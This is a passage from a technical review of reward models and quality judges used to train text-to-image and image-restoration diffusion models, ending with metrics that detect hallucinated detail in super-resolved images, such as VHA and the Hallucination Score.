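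To test the idea, Ba and colleagues had a language model expand simple prompts into detailed ones and generated images from both with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo. With the detailed prompts, the score on CLIP, which was never trained on human preferences, fell clearly from 0.340 to 0.326, and the ImageReward score fell from 0.955 to 0.914. The change was negligible on HPS (0.277 to 0.276) and PickScore (22.03 to 22.01), the two preference models that recent systems use most. The aesthetic score, which ignores the prompt, rose from 6.56 to 6.78.

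Ba and colleagues built two new judges. The ICT (image-contained-text) score measures only whether the image contains what the text describes. Its training target for ordinary images is CLIP's score divided by a threshold and capped at 1, so scores above the threshold get no extra reward and extra detail isn't penalized. The HP (high-preference) score uses only the image and is trained to rank images by quality. Multiplying the two scores gives ICT-HP.

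The training data consisted of image pairs from PickScore's dataset of human choices, with a third image added to each pair. The third image was made by a newer generator from an expanded prompt and was assumed to be better than the other two. The table gives each judge's accuracy.

| Judge | People's choice between two images | New image over people's choice |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3% | 52.8% |
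| HPSv2 | 67.0% | 71.6% |
| PickScore | 74.8% | 75.4% |
| ICT | 64.7% | 100% |
| HP | 65.0% | 100% |
| ICT-HP | 66.4% | 100% |

Ba and colleagues report that their judges are about 10 percentage points more accurate than PickScore on average. All of that gain comes from comparisons involving the new images, where the researchers assumed the ranking. On the choices people actually made, ICT-HP is about 8 points worse than PickScore. A score of 100% on the comparisons involving new images also suggests that the judges learned to recognise the newer generator's images, which would be much easier than judging quality. HPSv2 and PickScore already rank the new image first more than 70% of the time, so they do not generally penalise rich detail.

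The new judges nevertheless worked well as rewards. Ba and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo with DRaFT-K, which passes the judge's gradient back to the generator. With plain CLIP as the reward, training collapsed and the GenEval score fell from 0.69 to 0.13. With ICT, it rose to 0.71. PickScore training gave the highest aesthetic score, 6.92, but accuracy on colours fell from 0.80 to 0.74, and they describe distorted colour and style. According to Hong and colleagues, *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* suggests that methods with access to the judge's gradient may be more prone to hacking. The collapse with CLIP fits this suggestion, but training with the other judges didn't collapse under the same method, so the gradient can't be the whole cause.

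Ten people compared images for 300 prompts, considering both how well the images matched the prompt and how visually appealing they were. They preferred images from the HP-trained model to those from the untrained model 71% of the time, compared with 67% for the ICT-HP model and 56% for the ICT model. They also preferred the ICT-HP model to the model trained on PickScore 71% of the time, and the HP model to the PickScore model 62% of the time. PickScore predicts people's choices in its own dataset more accurately than HP or ICT-HP, yet people preferred the images from models trained on those two judges.

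## Quality scores as rewards for super-resolution and other restoration

A restored image must look good and also match its input. A program that sharpens a photograph of a dog has to show that particular dog, whereas a text-to-image generator given the prompt "a dog" can show any dog. A no-reference judge measures only how good the output looks, so training can raise the score by making the program change the dog.

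Restoration researchers usually have the ground truth, the clean original that the model should recover. Most models first go through supervised fine-tuning on pairs of damaged and clean photographs, then reinforcement learning. Researchers can also use the ground truth to measure fidelity directly with PSNR, LPIPS or DISTS. For photographs that have no original, they can use only no-reference scores.

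Restorations also vary less because the input image constrains them. GRPO learns from differences within a group of outputs, but restorations of one photograph made from different starting noise differ mainly in fine texture. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this "pseudo-diversity" in *OARS* and argue that training on such outputs often fits the model to random texture.

They also used SRIQA-Bench to measure how well judges rank restorations of the same photograph. When both outputs came from generative methods, DISTS agreed with human preferences 63.9% of the time, Q-Insight 71.0% and CLIP-IQA+ 72.5%. The benchmark includes easy pairs as well as close ones, so accuracy is probably lower on the small differences that training depends on.

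### Distance to the ground truth as a reward

In *Enhancing Diffusion-based Restoration Models via Difficulty-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with IQA Reward*, Xu, Chu and colleagues (2025; not the Xu team behind ImageReward) concluded that DeQA's score worked well as a reward, while rewarding closeness to the available ground truth had no positive effect. They brightened low-light photographs and removed rain, motion blur and defocus blur, but did not test super-resolution.

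They started from diffusion models that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. DeQA scores an estimate of the clean image at every denoising step, because an early mistake tends to persist to the end. Each image in a batch also gets a difficulty weight

w_i = ‖y_i − g_i‖ / max_j ‖y_j − g_j‖

where y_i is the model's output and g_i the ground truth. The weight divides training between the ground truth and the judge:

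loss = Σ (1 − w_i) · supervised loss_i + Σ w_i · reinforcement loss_i

plus an optional KL penalty. If three images have errors of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, their weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The first image trains on the judge alone, and the third mostly on the ground truth.

Xu and colleagues describe this as a gradual shift from using the judge to find new solutions to relying on the ground truth as the outputs improve. The formula does not guarantee this shift, because the weights are relative. If all three errors halve, the weights stay the same, and the model always trains on the worst image in each batch using only the judge, however good that image has become.

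The table gives PSNR on LOL-real, a set of low-light photographs with well-lit originals. The middle column gives results for the model trained for the same number of extra steps on the supervised loss, weighted towards hard images, without a judge.

| Model | Before | Extra supervised training | Reinforcement learning with DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffBIR | 16.89 | 17.35 | 22.11 |
| StableSR | 20.39 | 21.68 | 22.47 |
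| PASD | 20.58 | 21.43 | 22.46 |
| FaithDiff | 22.05 | 22.37 | 23.12 |

Training with the judge improved every model, although for StableSR more than half of the improvement came from extra supervised training alone. Results on rain and blur also improved, with DiffBIR's PSNR on GoPro, a motion-blur dataset, rising from 27.99 to 29.76. Those comparisons have no baseline with only the extra supervised training, so some of the gain may not come from the judge.

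### Why the judge did better than the ground truth

Xu and colleagues give two reasons why the ground-truth reward performed poorly. Supervised fine-tuning has already minimised the distance to the ground truth, so rewarding the same thing adds little. They also argue that steering an output towards one exact point is unstable, and show that the ground-truth reward curve fluctuates while DeQA's rises steadily.

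The paper's own figures show that the ground-truth reward helped more than its conclusion suggests, though much less than DeQA. The reward raised DiffBIR's PSNR on LOL-real from 16.89 to 18.54. Across LOL-real and a synthetic low-light dataset, it improved seven of eight measurements and worsened only LPIPS on LOL-real, from 0.1139 to 0.1186. The published formula lacks a minus sign and would reward distance from the ground truth, but the rise in PSNR suggests that this is a misprint.

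They explain DeQA's advantage with optimal transport, a theory for measuring how far apart two collections are by matching their members with the least total movement. They argue that a judge trained on real photographs moves the outputs as a group towards the distribution of good images. Two collections from the same distribution are closer together, so the final match to the ground truth should be easier.

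But the optimal matching can pair an output with the wrong original. Suppose a model turned photograph A into a perfect copy of B, and B into a perfect copy of A. The two collections would match exactly, even though both restorations would be wrong. The argument also holds only if a high DeQA score means that the outputs follow the distribution of real photographs, and a single number can't establish that.

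Brightness may be a simpler explanation. DiffBIR gained 5.2 points of PSNR, so its mean squared error fell by about 70%. An output that is too dark everywhere has a large error at every pixel, and DeQA probably gives it a low score too. Raising the score would then correct the brightness without using the original image. This would also explain why DiffBIR gained only 1.1 points on average over five rain datasets, where overall brightness is less of a problem. Xu and colleagues did not test this.

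The choice of judge made little difference. DiffBIR scored 22.04 on LOL-real with Q-Align as the reward and 21.51 with CLIP-IQA. The score rose to 23.37 when the team collected quality labels for the model's new outputs, retrained the judge on them and ran reinforcement learning again.

### CLIP-IQA as a reward for super-resolution

CLIP-IQA was a much worse reward when Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *FinPercep-RM*, used it for super-resolution. (This is not the Liu team behind Flow-GRPO.) They trained DiffBIR, SeeSR and DiT4SR on it with ReFL, which uses the judge's gradient, and tested each model on four sets of real low-resolution photographs. CLIP-IQA's own score rose in all 12 cases. The MUSIQ, MANIQA and LIQE scores fell in all 12, and LPIPS became worse in all six cases where originals exist. Here are the results for DiT4SR on the RealSR dataset:

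| Reward | CLIP-IQA | MUSIQ | MANIQA | LIQE | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 68.07 | 0.661 | 3.98 | 0.319 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.596 | 66.79 | 0.642 | 3.86 | 0.332 |
| FinPercep-RM | 0.598 | 70.89 | 0.678 | 4.29 | 0.302 |

The example images produced after training on CLIP-IQA have local artifacts and look painted. CLIP-IQA also failed with GRPO and with DPO (direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs). Neither method needs the judge's gradient, so the gradient wasn't the cause.

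Liu and colleagues blame the use of one score for the whole image. That score barely changes when a small area has the wrong texture, so a generator can add false detail to small areas with little effect on its reward. This may also explain why CLIP-IQA worked for Xu and colleagues, since wrong brightness affects the whole picture and a single score can reflect it. Their method also kept training on the ground truth for most images.

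### A judge that maps the flaws

FinPercep-RM, the replacement judge, estimates where the flaws are before it scores the image. An encoder taken from CLIP-IQA extracts features, and a decoder turns them into a map M with a value from 0 to 1 at every pixel, where a higher value means a worse flaw. The score is

score = MLP(f ⊙ M)

where f is the encoder's deepest set of features, ⊙ multiplies the features by a shrunken copy of the map, position by position, and MLP is a small network. Where the map is close to zero, the features disappear. The score therefore depends mainly on the flawed areas, and all images with an empty map get nearly the same score.

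Training such a judge requires images whose flaws have known positions. Liu and colleagues built 30,000 of them, a dataset called FGR-30k, without asking anyone to mark flaws:

1. Damage a good photograph and restore it with a diffusion model.
2. Cut out a region of the restored image, either a random shape or a whole object, and paste it into the original.
3. Compare the composite with the original, both pixel by pixel and through the features of DINOv3, a general-purpose image network. The combined difference is the correct map.

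The judge learns to reproduce the map. It also learns to score the original above the composite and the composite above the full restoration, through the loss

max(0, m₁ − (S_composite − S_restored)) + max(0, m₂ − (S_original − S_composite))

where m₁ and m₂ are the smallest gaps that avoid a penalty. A third term keeps the scores of original photographs close to those CLIP-IQA gave them, so that the scale does not drift between versions of the judge.

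Under these labels, any difference from the original counts as a flaw, even a patch of leaves that looks just as natural. The labels also rest on the assumption that the original always looks better. Chen and colleagues found many exceptions, but their enhancer worked on intact photographs. The assumption is safer when the input is a deliberately degraded copy of the original.

The trained judge receives only the restored image. It can learn to recognize diffusion artifacts, but it can't determine whether a sharp, well-formed window was in the degraded input.

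### Making the judge stricter in stages

When the generator trained on the full judge from the start, the reward oscillated and training became unstable, so Liu and colleagues introduced the judge in stages. They first trained the generator on plain CLIP-IQA. They then attached a small decoder, trained the judge on FGR-30k, and switched the generator to the new judge. In later stages, they enlarged the decoder, added small modules to the encoder, and switched the generator to each new version.

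The schedule accounts for much of the improvement. Training with it raised DiT4SR's MUSIQ score on RealLQ250, a set of photographs without originals, from 71.83 to 73.46, while training without it raised the score only to 71.98. Keeping the judge at full size and gradually increasing the weight of the map and ranking losses gave 72.84.

Every version of the judge trains on the same 30,000 composites, whatever the generator produces, although Liu and colleagues call the process "co-evolutionary". If DiT4SR developed a new kind of flaw halfway through training, later versions of FinPercep-RM would penalise it only if it resembled something in FGR-30k. Adv-GRPO, by contrast, retrains its judge on the generator's current images when they begin to outscore the references.

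In five of the 12 cases, the generator trained on FinPercep-RM had a higher CLIP-IQA score than the one trained on CLIP-IQA itself, which casts some doubt on the comparison between the two rewards. Optimising a score directly should normally raise it the most, so the CLIP-IQA runs may have ended well before the score stopped rising. Longer runs could have raised it further, though probably with more damage to the images.

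### A reward that includes the input

COMPASS, the judge in Zhao and colleagues' OARS system, looks at the low-resolution input along with the output. It predicts three numbers: the quality of the input, Q_LR; the quality of the output, Q_SR; and the fidelity F of the change between them. Quality runs from 1 to 5 and fidelity from 0 to 1. The reward is

R = F · Q_LR + F^(Q_LR/γ) · (Q_SR − Q_LR)

with γ = 7. The first term measures how much of the input's quality survives. The second adds the gain in quality, reduced when fidelity is low. Both make fidelity matter more when the input is already good.

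Suppose a cautious restoration has a fidelity of 0.9 and gains 0.3 in quality, while a bold one has a fidelity of 0.8 and gains 0.6.

| Restoration | Reward, poor input (Q_LR = 1.5) | Reward, good input (Q_LR = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1.64 | 3.88 |
| Bold | 1.77 | 3.73 |

The bold restoration scores higher when the input is poor, and the cautious one scores higher when the input is good. This seems right because a badly blurred photograph has little detail to lose.

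In this example, the first term almost entirely determines which restoration gets the higher reward. If the exponent did not reduce the gain, the rewards would be 1.65 and 1.80 for the poor input and 3.90 and 3.80 for the good one, so the same restorations would still score higher. The exponent also made little difference to how well COMPASS agreed with people. With a fixed combination of fidelity and gain, COMPASS ordered 82.3% of the pairs in SRIQA-Bench correctly, compared with 83.1% for the full formula.

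### Rewarding only the gain in quality

To test the fidelity terms, Zhao and colleagues also trained with the gain alone, Q_SR − Q_LR. The model produced severe artifacts, and its outputs drifted away from the inputs.

Rewarding the gain in quality over the input is nearly the same here as rewarding the output's quality score alone. All the outputs in a group come from the same input, so the input's quality, Q_LR, is the same for each, apart from any variation in COMPASS's estimate. Training compares each reward with the group's average, so Q_LR cancels out.

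The table compares rewards on RealSR. The first row is the model after supervised fine-tuning. RALI is a lighter no-reference judge that shares some developers with OARS.

| Reward | PSNR | DISTS (lower is better) | LIQE | MUSIQ | MANIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.71 | 0.220 | 3.81 | 68.57 | 0.490 |
| HPSv2 | 22.91 | 0.224 | 3.83 | 68.68 | 0.497 |
| RALI | 20.83 | 0.247 | 3.97 | 71.03 | 0.540 |
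| Gain only | 21.38 | 0.241 | 4.37 | 71.83 | 0.560 |
| Gain reduced by low fidelity | 21.89 | 0.232 | 4.24 | 70.94 | 0.543 |
| Full COMPASS reward | 22.36 | 0.224 | 4.30 | 71.41 | 0.528 |

The gain-only model scores better than the model trained on the full reward on LIQE, MUSIQ and MANIQA, so choosing between them by no-reference scores would favor the model with severe artifacts. The gain-only model does worse on PSNR and DISTS. Each of the two fidelity terms recovers about half of the PSNR that the full reward recovers.

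Using HPSv2, a preference model for generated images, as the reward hardly changed the restoration model, probably because HPSv2 is not sensitive enough to the fine detail that separates one restoration from another.

### How COMPASS learned to score

To build COMPASS's training set, Zhao and colleagues collected 1,600 low-quality photographs from the internet, degraded 800 clean ones, and enlarged them all with 12 super-resolution methods. People did not rate the resulting images directly. For images made from the 800 clean photographs, the fidelity label is 1 minus the DISTS distance between the output and the original. COMPASS learns to predict this label without seeing the original.

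The quality labels combine two judges. Q-Insight scores every image, which puts different scenes on one scale. A second model, trained on the human comparisons that Chen and colleagues collected, compares all the restorations of each photograph and gives each a rank score r between 0 and 1. A straight line then converts r to Q-Insight's scale:

label = α · r + β

with α and β fitted separately for each photograph. Zhao and colleagues say that this preserves the ranking, but it does so only if α is positive. If r is 1, 0.5 and 0 for three restorations and Q-Insight scores them 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4, the best fit has α = −0.4 and reverses the ranking. They don't mention a rule against this, and the two judges are most likely to conflict when the restorations are close in quality.

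The procedure still improved the judge. Before the team added fidelity, using these labels instead of plain scores raised accuracy on SRIQA-Bench from 78.8% to 81.5%. On pairs from generative methods, the finished COMPASS reached 78.3%. A-FINE reached 78.9%, but it needs the original photograph.

### Training in the OARS system

OARS starts from Qwen-Image-Edit, a general image-editing model, and trains it in three stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning on image pairs. The second is reinforcement learning on photographs whose originals are available, so DISTS measures fidelity directly and COMPASS doesn't have to predict it. The third uses 800 real low-quality photographs and COMPASS alone.

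In both reinforcement stages, the system makes 24 outputs for each input and converts each reward s into a weight

r = 0.5 + 0.5 · clip((s − mean) / std, −1, 1)

where the clip limits the value to the range from −1 to 1. It then trains with DiffusionNFT, an existing method that doesn't need the probability of each denoising step. Let v_old be the old model's predicted direction from noise to picture, and v the direction that ordinary supervised training on this output would teach. For a single output, the loss is lowest when the new prediction is

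v_old + (2r − 1) · (v − v_old)

An average output has r = 0.5 and leaves the model unchanged. An output at least one standard deviation above average has r = 1, and the model moves towards it. The model moves away by the same amount from an output at least that far below average. Clipping limits the influence of extreme scores, much as win rates do in Pref-GRPO. The system also discards groups with high, nearly equal rewards, because normalisation would amplify trivial differences within them.

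Zhao and colleagues report that this method trained 5 to 10 times faster than Flow-GRPO. With COMPASS as the reward, Flow-GRPO also ended with lower PSNR (21.82) and MUSIQ (69.83) scores, but they ran it with its default settings, so tuning might narrow the difference.

The choice of starting model mattered more than the third stage. Reinforcement learning trains a small set of added weights on the original editing model, whose outputs vary more than the fine-tuned model's, and the team then merges these weights into the fine-tuned model. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to the fine-tuned model, PSNR on RealSR was 21.31, compared with 22.36 for the merged version, and LIQE was also lower.

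The MUSIQ score rose from 68.57 to 71.02 by the end of the second stage, and the third stage added only 0.40. Most of the improvement therefore came while the model still had originals to keep it close to the input. That is encouraging for restoration work with paired data, but COMPASS's predicted fidelity is less well tested than a reader might assume from the final figures.

OARS also maintains its starting model's fidelity but doesn't improve it. SeeSR, an older diffusion method, has a PSNR of 24.34 on RealSR and a better LPIPS than OARS (0.275 compared with 0.310), though its no-reference scores are lower.

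### Limiting the images a model can make

In *IQPFR*, Hu, He and colleagues (2025) restore damaged photographs of faces by maximising a no-reference score directly, but they restrict what the model can generate. They argue that ground truth limits the quality of restoration, because most photographs in FFHQ, a standard training set of 70,000 faces, get only middling-to-good scores from quality judges. A model that learns to match them will reproduce their average quality.

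The restriction comes from a codebook, a fixed list of small feature patterns learned from good photographs. An encoder divides an image into a grid, the system replaces the features in each cell with an entry from the codebook, and a decoder draws the image from those entries. Hu and colleagues use two codebooks, one learned from all the training faces and the other only from those that score above a threshold.

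To restore a face, a transformer network takes the damaged photograph and a target quality score, and selects entries from both codebooks. During training, the target is the score of the ground-truth photograph, so the network learns what faces of different quality look like. For restoration, the team sets the target to the maximum.

The encoder and the transformer train on

loss = feature error + 0.5 · code error − 0.1 · quality score

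The first two terms push the features and the chosen entries towards those of the ground truth. The third raises the average score of three judges: MUSIQ and TOPIQ, both trained on faces, and Q-Align.

Hu and colleagues argue that a codebook reduces the number of images that can fool a judge because it allows only a finite set of outputs. Finiteness can't be the main reason, because an ordinary image file also has a finite number of possible values. The extended version, *Beyond Ground-Truth* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2026), uses a 16 by 16 grid and 1,024 entries per codebook, so each codebook allows about 10^770 combinations. The content of the entries probably matters more. They come from good-quality photographs, and the decoder learned to turn them into such photographs, so it can't easily produce arbitrary pixel noise.

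When Hu and colleagues maximised the score without the codebook restriction, it reached 0.93 but the face looked unnatural. With the restriction, the score was only 0.87 and the face looked much better. This supports the idea, but they show one example of each and report no human ratings for this comparison.

Xiao and colleagues measured how much each part of their method contributes on WebPhoto-Test, a set of real damaged face photos. TOPIQ (faces) and Q-Align are two of the judges used in training. The MUSIQ version in this table was trained on KonIQ-10k instead of faces.

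| System | TOPIQ (faces) | Q-Align | MUSIQ (KonIQ-10k) | CLIP-IQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One codebook | 0.757 | 3.78 | 73.53 | 0.742 |
| With target score | 0.790 | 4.03 | 75.95 | 0.768 |
| With second codebook | 0.806 | 4.16 | 76.04 | 0.776 |
| With score maximisation | 0.822 | 4.23 | 76.86 | 0.783 |

Maximising the score contributes at most a quarter of the total gain on each measure. The target score contributes the most and is also safer, since the model only learns to imitate real photographs that scored well.

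The codebook doesn't ensure that the restored face belongs to the right person. Hu and colleagues warn that a judge that gives higher scores to blue eyes could lead the model to produce them, and they average three judges to reduce such biases. The codebook would allow blue eyes because they are common in good-quality photographs. Only the feature and code errors penalize a change in eye colour, and they apply during training, when the true colour is known.

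### Gains that come from the training judges

The four designs restrict training in different places, and for each of them, some of the reported results come from a judge that was also used in training. Xu and colleagues chart DeQA scores before and after reinforcement learning, but their main comparisons use other measures.

| Design | Main constraint | Judges used in training | Same judges in the main results |
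|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty-adaptive training | A supervised loss on easier images | DeQA | None |
| FinPercep-RM | A reward that locates flaws, introduced in stages | CLIP-IQA, then FinPercep-RM | CLIP-IQA |
| OARS | Fidelity inside the reward | Q-Insight and DISTS, through COMPASS's labels | Both |
| Codebook, on faces | The set of possible outputs | MUSIQ and TOPIQ for faces, Q-Align | All three |

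The overlap matters most for faces. On CelebA-Test, a set of artificially damaged faces, Hu and colleagues' method beat InterLCM, the strongest rival, on all three training judges. InterLCM did better on two unrelated judges, scoring 0.753 to their 0.743 on ARNIQA and leading slightly on MDFS. Their main comparison on this dataset uses only no-reference scores, even though the original images exist and could be used to check whether the restored faces still match.

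Xiao and colleagues provide better evidence on other tasks. For low-light, underwater and backlit photographs, they train with MUSIQ, CLIP-IQA and BRISQUE and measure the results partly with PSNR and SSIM. On the low-light dataset LOL-v1, they reached a PSNR of 25.72, against 25.35 for the best earlier method. These gains are small, but PSNR and SSIM were not among the judges used in training.

OARS raised the Q-Insight score on RealSR from 3.55 to 3.70, but this is weak evidence of improvement because Q-Insight supplied the quality labels. Training also used DISTS, yet the DISTS score got slightly worse, so the overlap gave OARS no advantage on that metric.

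A judge that took no part in training can still share the training judge's weaknesses. LIQE, MUSIQ, MANIQA and TOPIQ all gave higher scores to the gain-only model, which produced severe artifacts, than to the model trained on the full COMPASS reward. FinPercep-RM's gains on MUSIQ, MANIQA and LIQE therefore need support from other evidence, especially for DiT4SR, the generator in most of its detailed tests. Q-Align and TOPIQ-FR scores matched human ratings less closely on DiT4SR's outputs than on those of any other diffusion method in DISRQAD. LPIPS is more informative here because it compares the output with the original, and it improved in all six cases with FinPercep-RM but worsened in all six with CLIP-IQA.

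## Whether judges notice invented detail in restored images

A restored photograph can look excellent and still show something that was never in the scene. Restoration researchers call this hallucination, a term that also covers content the restoration loses or alters. Hallucination matters most when the affected detail carries meaning, as a digit or a face does.

### Why one small image fits many sharp ones

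A super-resolution model that enlarges an image from 128 by 128 pixels to 512 by 512 has to produce 16 pixels for every one it receives. Bahat and Michaeli (2019), in *Explorable Super Resolution*, write the loss of detail as

y = Hx

where x is the original, y is the small image and H is a matrix that blurs and shrinks. With 16 unknowns for every equation, infinitely many images x give exactly the same y.

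A network's output x̂ usually matches y only roughly when shrunk. Bahat and Michaeli therefore move it to the nearest image that matches exactly:

x̂ − Hᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹(Hx̂ − y)

The bracketed term is the difference between the shrunken output and the input, and the rest of the formula corrects only that difference. The correction can never increase the squared error, but it hardly reduces it. For EDSR, a network that enlarges images fourfold, PSNR rose from 30.30 to 30.37. Nearly all of the error was in detail that the input doesn't determine.

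In an example from Bahat and Michaeli, the middle digit of a number plate was a 1, but the super-resolution network ESRGAN drew something closer to a 0. With an editing tool, they turned the digit into a 0, a 1 and an 8, each with only minor artifacts. All three versions shrink to exactly the same low-resolution input.

Suppose one car's plate has a 1 where another's has a 0, and photographs of the two cars shrink to the same small image. A restoration model that adds no randomness returns the same picture for both, say with a crisp 0. That picture is right for one car and wrong for the other, but a no-reference judge must give it the same score in both cases because the pixels are identical, however much data the judge was trained on. Such a judge can penalise an invented detail only if the model draws it badly.

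Access to the input helps a judge detect restorations that contradict it, as the fidelity term in Zhao and colleagues' OARS can. It doesn't help with the number plate, because both digits fit the input. Human ratings of appearance have the same limit. Kukuzei and colleagues acknowledge this for DISRQAD, whose raters saw neither the input nor the original.

### Looking good and being true to the scene

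In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) distinguish how natural a restored image looks from how far it departs from the original. They prove that a method at the limit of what is possible can improve one only by worsening the other, however that departure is measured.

*Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues, 2024) shows that if a restoration method's outputs are statistically indistinguishable from real images, the uncertainty of its errors is at least twice the problem's inherent uncertainty. Inherent uncertainty here means the spread of originals that could have produced a given input.

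A single-pixel example explains the factor of two. Suppose that, given the input, the pixel's true brightness follows a bell curve with variance 100. A method that always outputs the average has errors with variance 100, but its images are blurry. To look real, the outputs must vary as real images do, so the method has to draw a value from the same bell curve. Given the input, that draw is independent of the true value, so the two variances add and the errors have variance 200.

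The theorem applies to every restoration method, but it treats all errors alike, whether or not they matter to viewers. A misplaced blade of grass adds to the uncertainty just as a wrong digit does.

### The Hallucination Score

In *Hallucination Score*, Ren, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to measure only the errors that people would mind. They define a hallucination as anything that could not plausibly have been in the low-resolution input. Content that differs from the original counts to the extent that people recognise it as wrong. Slightly different tree bark is acceptable, but a changed face or garbled text is not.

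GPT-4o receives the input, the original and the restored image, and scores the restored image from 1 (significant hallucinations) to 5 (none), under instructions not to count blur or missing detail. Eleven people rated 276 outputs of PASD, SeeSR and StableSR on the same scale, and GPT-4o's scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the average human rating.

Ren and colleagues then scored 12,000 outputs of four methods. MUSIQ's correlation with the Hallucination Score, where higher means less hallucination, was −0.23, so images with higher MUSIQ scores tended to contain more hallucination. Sharpness probably explains much of this, because a blurry image has little detail that could be wrong. Bicubic enlargement, which leaves images blurry, got a Hallucination Score of 4.67 and a MUSIQ score of 19.9, while SeeSR got 2.99 and 68.7. A model trained on the Hallucination Score alone could therefore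 do well by leaving images blurry.

Other researchers have begun to use the score to compare methods. *Detail Continuation over a Trustworthy Coarse Scale for Autoregressive Super-Resolution* (2026) reports 3.31 for its own method, against 3.19 for FaithDiff and 2.93 for SeeSR, on 100 images chosen for their risk of hallucination.

### What people see and judges miss

The largest human test came in October 2026. Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *VHA*, shrank 90 photographs from RealSR to a quarter of their width and height and restored each one with six generative methods: StableSR, DiffBIR, SeeSR, OSEDiff, PURE and VOSR. The resulting benchmark, VHA-bench, has 540 outputs. Two hundred participants each compared 54 outputs with the originals and rated them from 1 (no hallucination) to 5 (severe), which gave about 20 ratings per output. They were instructed to ignore differences only in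 sharpness or noise.

The table gives rank correlations with the average human rating. Positive values mean agreement about which images contain more hallucination.

| Judge | Sees the original? | SRCC |
|---|---|---|
| MUSIQ | no | −0.008 |
| DeQA | no | 0.145 |
| VisualQuality-R1 | no | 0.175 |
| DISTS | yes | 0.066 |
| LPIPS | yes | 0.083 |
| PSNR | yes | 0.162 |
| A-FINE | yes | 0.173 |
| Distance between CLIP features | yes | 0.282 |
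| Qwen3-VL, asked directly for a rating | yes | 0.497 |
| Qwen3-VL with the Hallucination Score prompt | yes | 0.543 |
| VHA | yes | 0.618 |
| VHA+ | yes | 0.659 |

If the 540 images were unrelated, a judge that measured nothing relevant would usually have a correlation between −0.08 and 0.08. MUSIQ is well inside that range and LPIPS is at its edge. The true range is somewhat wider because each scene appears in six images.

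Unlike MUSIQ, LPIPS and DISTS compare the restored image with the original, so their low correlations need another explanation. One likely cause is averaging, which dilutes the effect of a small wrong area in a large correct image. In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this using brain scans to which they had added false structures. They measured how often each judge scored the false scan worse than a clean one, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. The rate was 50% to 54% for LPIPS and DISTS, and 72% to 82% for a judge that smooths both images and gives the most weight to the worst-matching patches.

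Like those for DISRQAD, the correlations pool images of different scenes, so they may understate how well the full-reference judges compare restorations of the same photograph. Ryou and colleagues don't report correlations within scenes.

### How VHA works

VHA stands for VQA-based hallucination assessment, where VQA is visual question answering, the task of answering questions about a picture. It uses Qwen3-VL-8B, an open multimodal language model, in five steps:

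1. The model lists things visible in the original that super-resolution might change. It looks for the type of scene, objects and readable text, and for colours, edges and textures.
2. For each item, it writes a specific question and a short answer.
3. It repeats both steps on the restored image, which gives a second set of questions and answers.
4. For every question in both sets, it computes the probability of the listed answer when shown the original, when shown the restored image and when shown no image.
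5. A formula combines these probabilities into one score.

For a question q with an answer of T tokens a₁, …, a_T, the average log-probability given an image I is

ℓ(I) = (1/T) Σ log p(a_t | I, q, a₁, …, a_{t−1})

and the answer score is

s(I) = ℓ(I) − ℓ(no image)

This measures how much the image supports the answer beyond what the wording of the question already suggests.

The forward score F uses the questions from the original and measures what the restoration lost or changed. It is the average of

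s(original) − s(restored)

where a question contributes zero unless s(original) is above −2. The reverse score R uses the questions from the restored image and measures what the restoration added. It is the average of

max(0, s(restored) − s(original) − 0.5)

where a question contributes zero unless s(restored) is above 0. The final score is H = F + R, and a higher value means more hallucination.

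In the number plate example, the model writes the question "What is the middle digit on the plate?" from the original image, with the answer "1". Suppose this answer has these invented probabilities: 0.8 given the original, 0.02 given the restored image and 0.1 given no image. Then s(original) = ln 0.8 − ln 0.1 = 2.08 and s(restored) = ln 0.02 − ln 0.1 = −1.61. The question adds 2.08 − (−1.61) = 3.69 to the forward sum.

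From the restored image, the model writes the same question with the answer "0". Suppose the probability of this answer is now 0.7 given the restored image, 0.05 given the original and 0.1 given no image. The answer scores are 1.95 for the restored image and −0.69 for the original, so the question adds 1.95 + 0.69 − 0.5 = 2.14 to the reverse sum. If each set has ten questions and the others show no difference, F is 0.37, R is 0.21 and H is 0.58.

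The no-image probability cancels out of both differences, so it affects only which questions count. The example also shows that averaging over questions dilutes a serious error, much as averaging over pixels does. The image pairs Ryou and colleagues used to train VHA+ have an average score of 0.75, so a restoration whose only fault is a wrong digit would count as better than average.

The sum of the forward and reverse scores had a correlation of 0.618 with human judgments, compared with 0.516 for the forward score alone and 0.465 for the reverse score alone. Questions about scenes, objects and text reached 0.539 by themselves, while those about colours, edges and textures reached only 0.204.

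The thresholds Ryou and colleagues chose also gave the highest linear correlation on VHA-bench, so the result may be slightly inflated. The other thresholds they tried gave rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.62, so the effect is small.

VHA and the Hallucination Score prompt both used Qwen3-VL-8B, so VHA's lead (0.618 compared with 0.543) doesn't come from a different underlying model. Part of it may come from VHA's continuous score, since the Hallucination Score takes only five values, which leaves many images tied. VHA also shows how much each question added to the total. The Hallucination Score comes with a written explanation, but nothing links the flaws listed there to the number.

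### A faster version for training

VHA takes 101 seconds for one pair of images and has no usable gradient from end to end, so Ryou and colleagues trained a small network, VHA+, to predict its score in 17 milliseconds. VHA+ passes each image through DINOv3, takes the single feature vector that summarises the whole image, and computes

predicted score = α · (1 − cos(z_original, z_restored)) + β

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and α and β are learned. Training also adjusts the last four blocks of DINOv3. The training images came from one restoration method, PiSA-SR, run at different settings and with inputs of different sizes.

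Without this training, the same distance had a correlation of 0.081 with human judgments. VHA+ reached 0.659 on six methods that had not supplied its training images. It did slightly better than VHA, whose scores it had learned to predict. Random errors in VHA's scores probably cancel out to some extent over a large training set.

### Fine-tuning a model on VHA+ and MUSIQ

Ryou and colleagues then fine-tuned VOSR for 1,000 updates on

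loss = VOSR's original loss + 0.1 · VHA+ − 0.001 · MUSIQ

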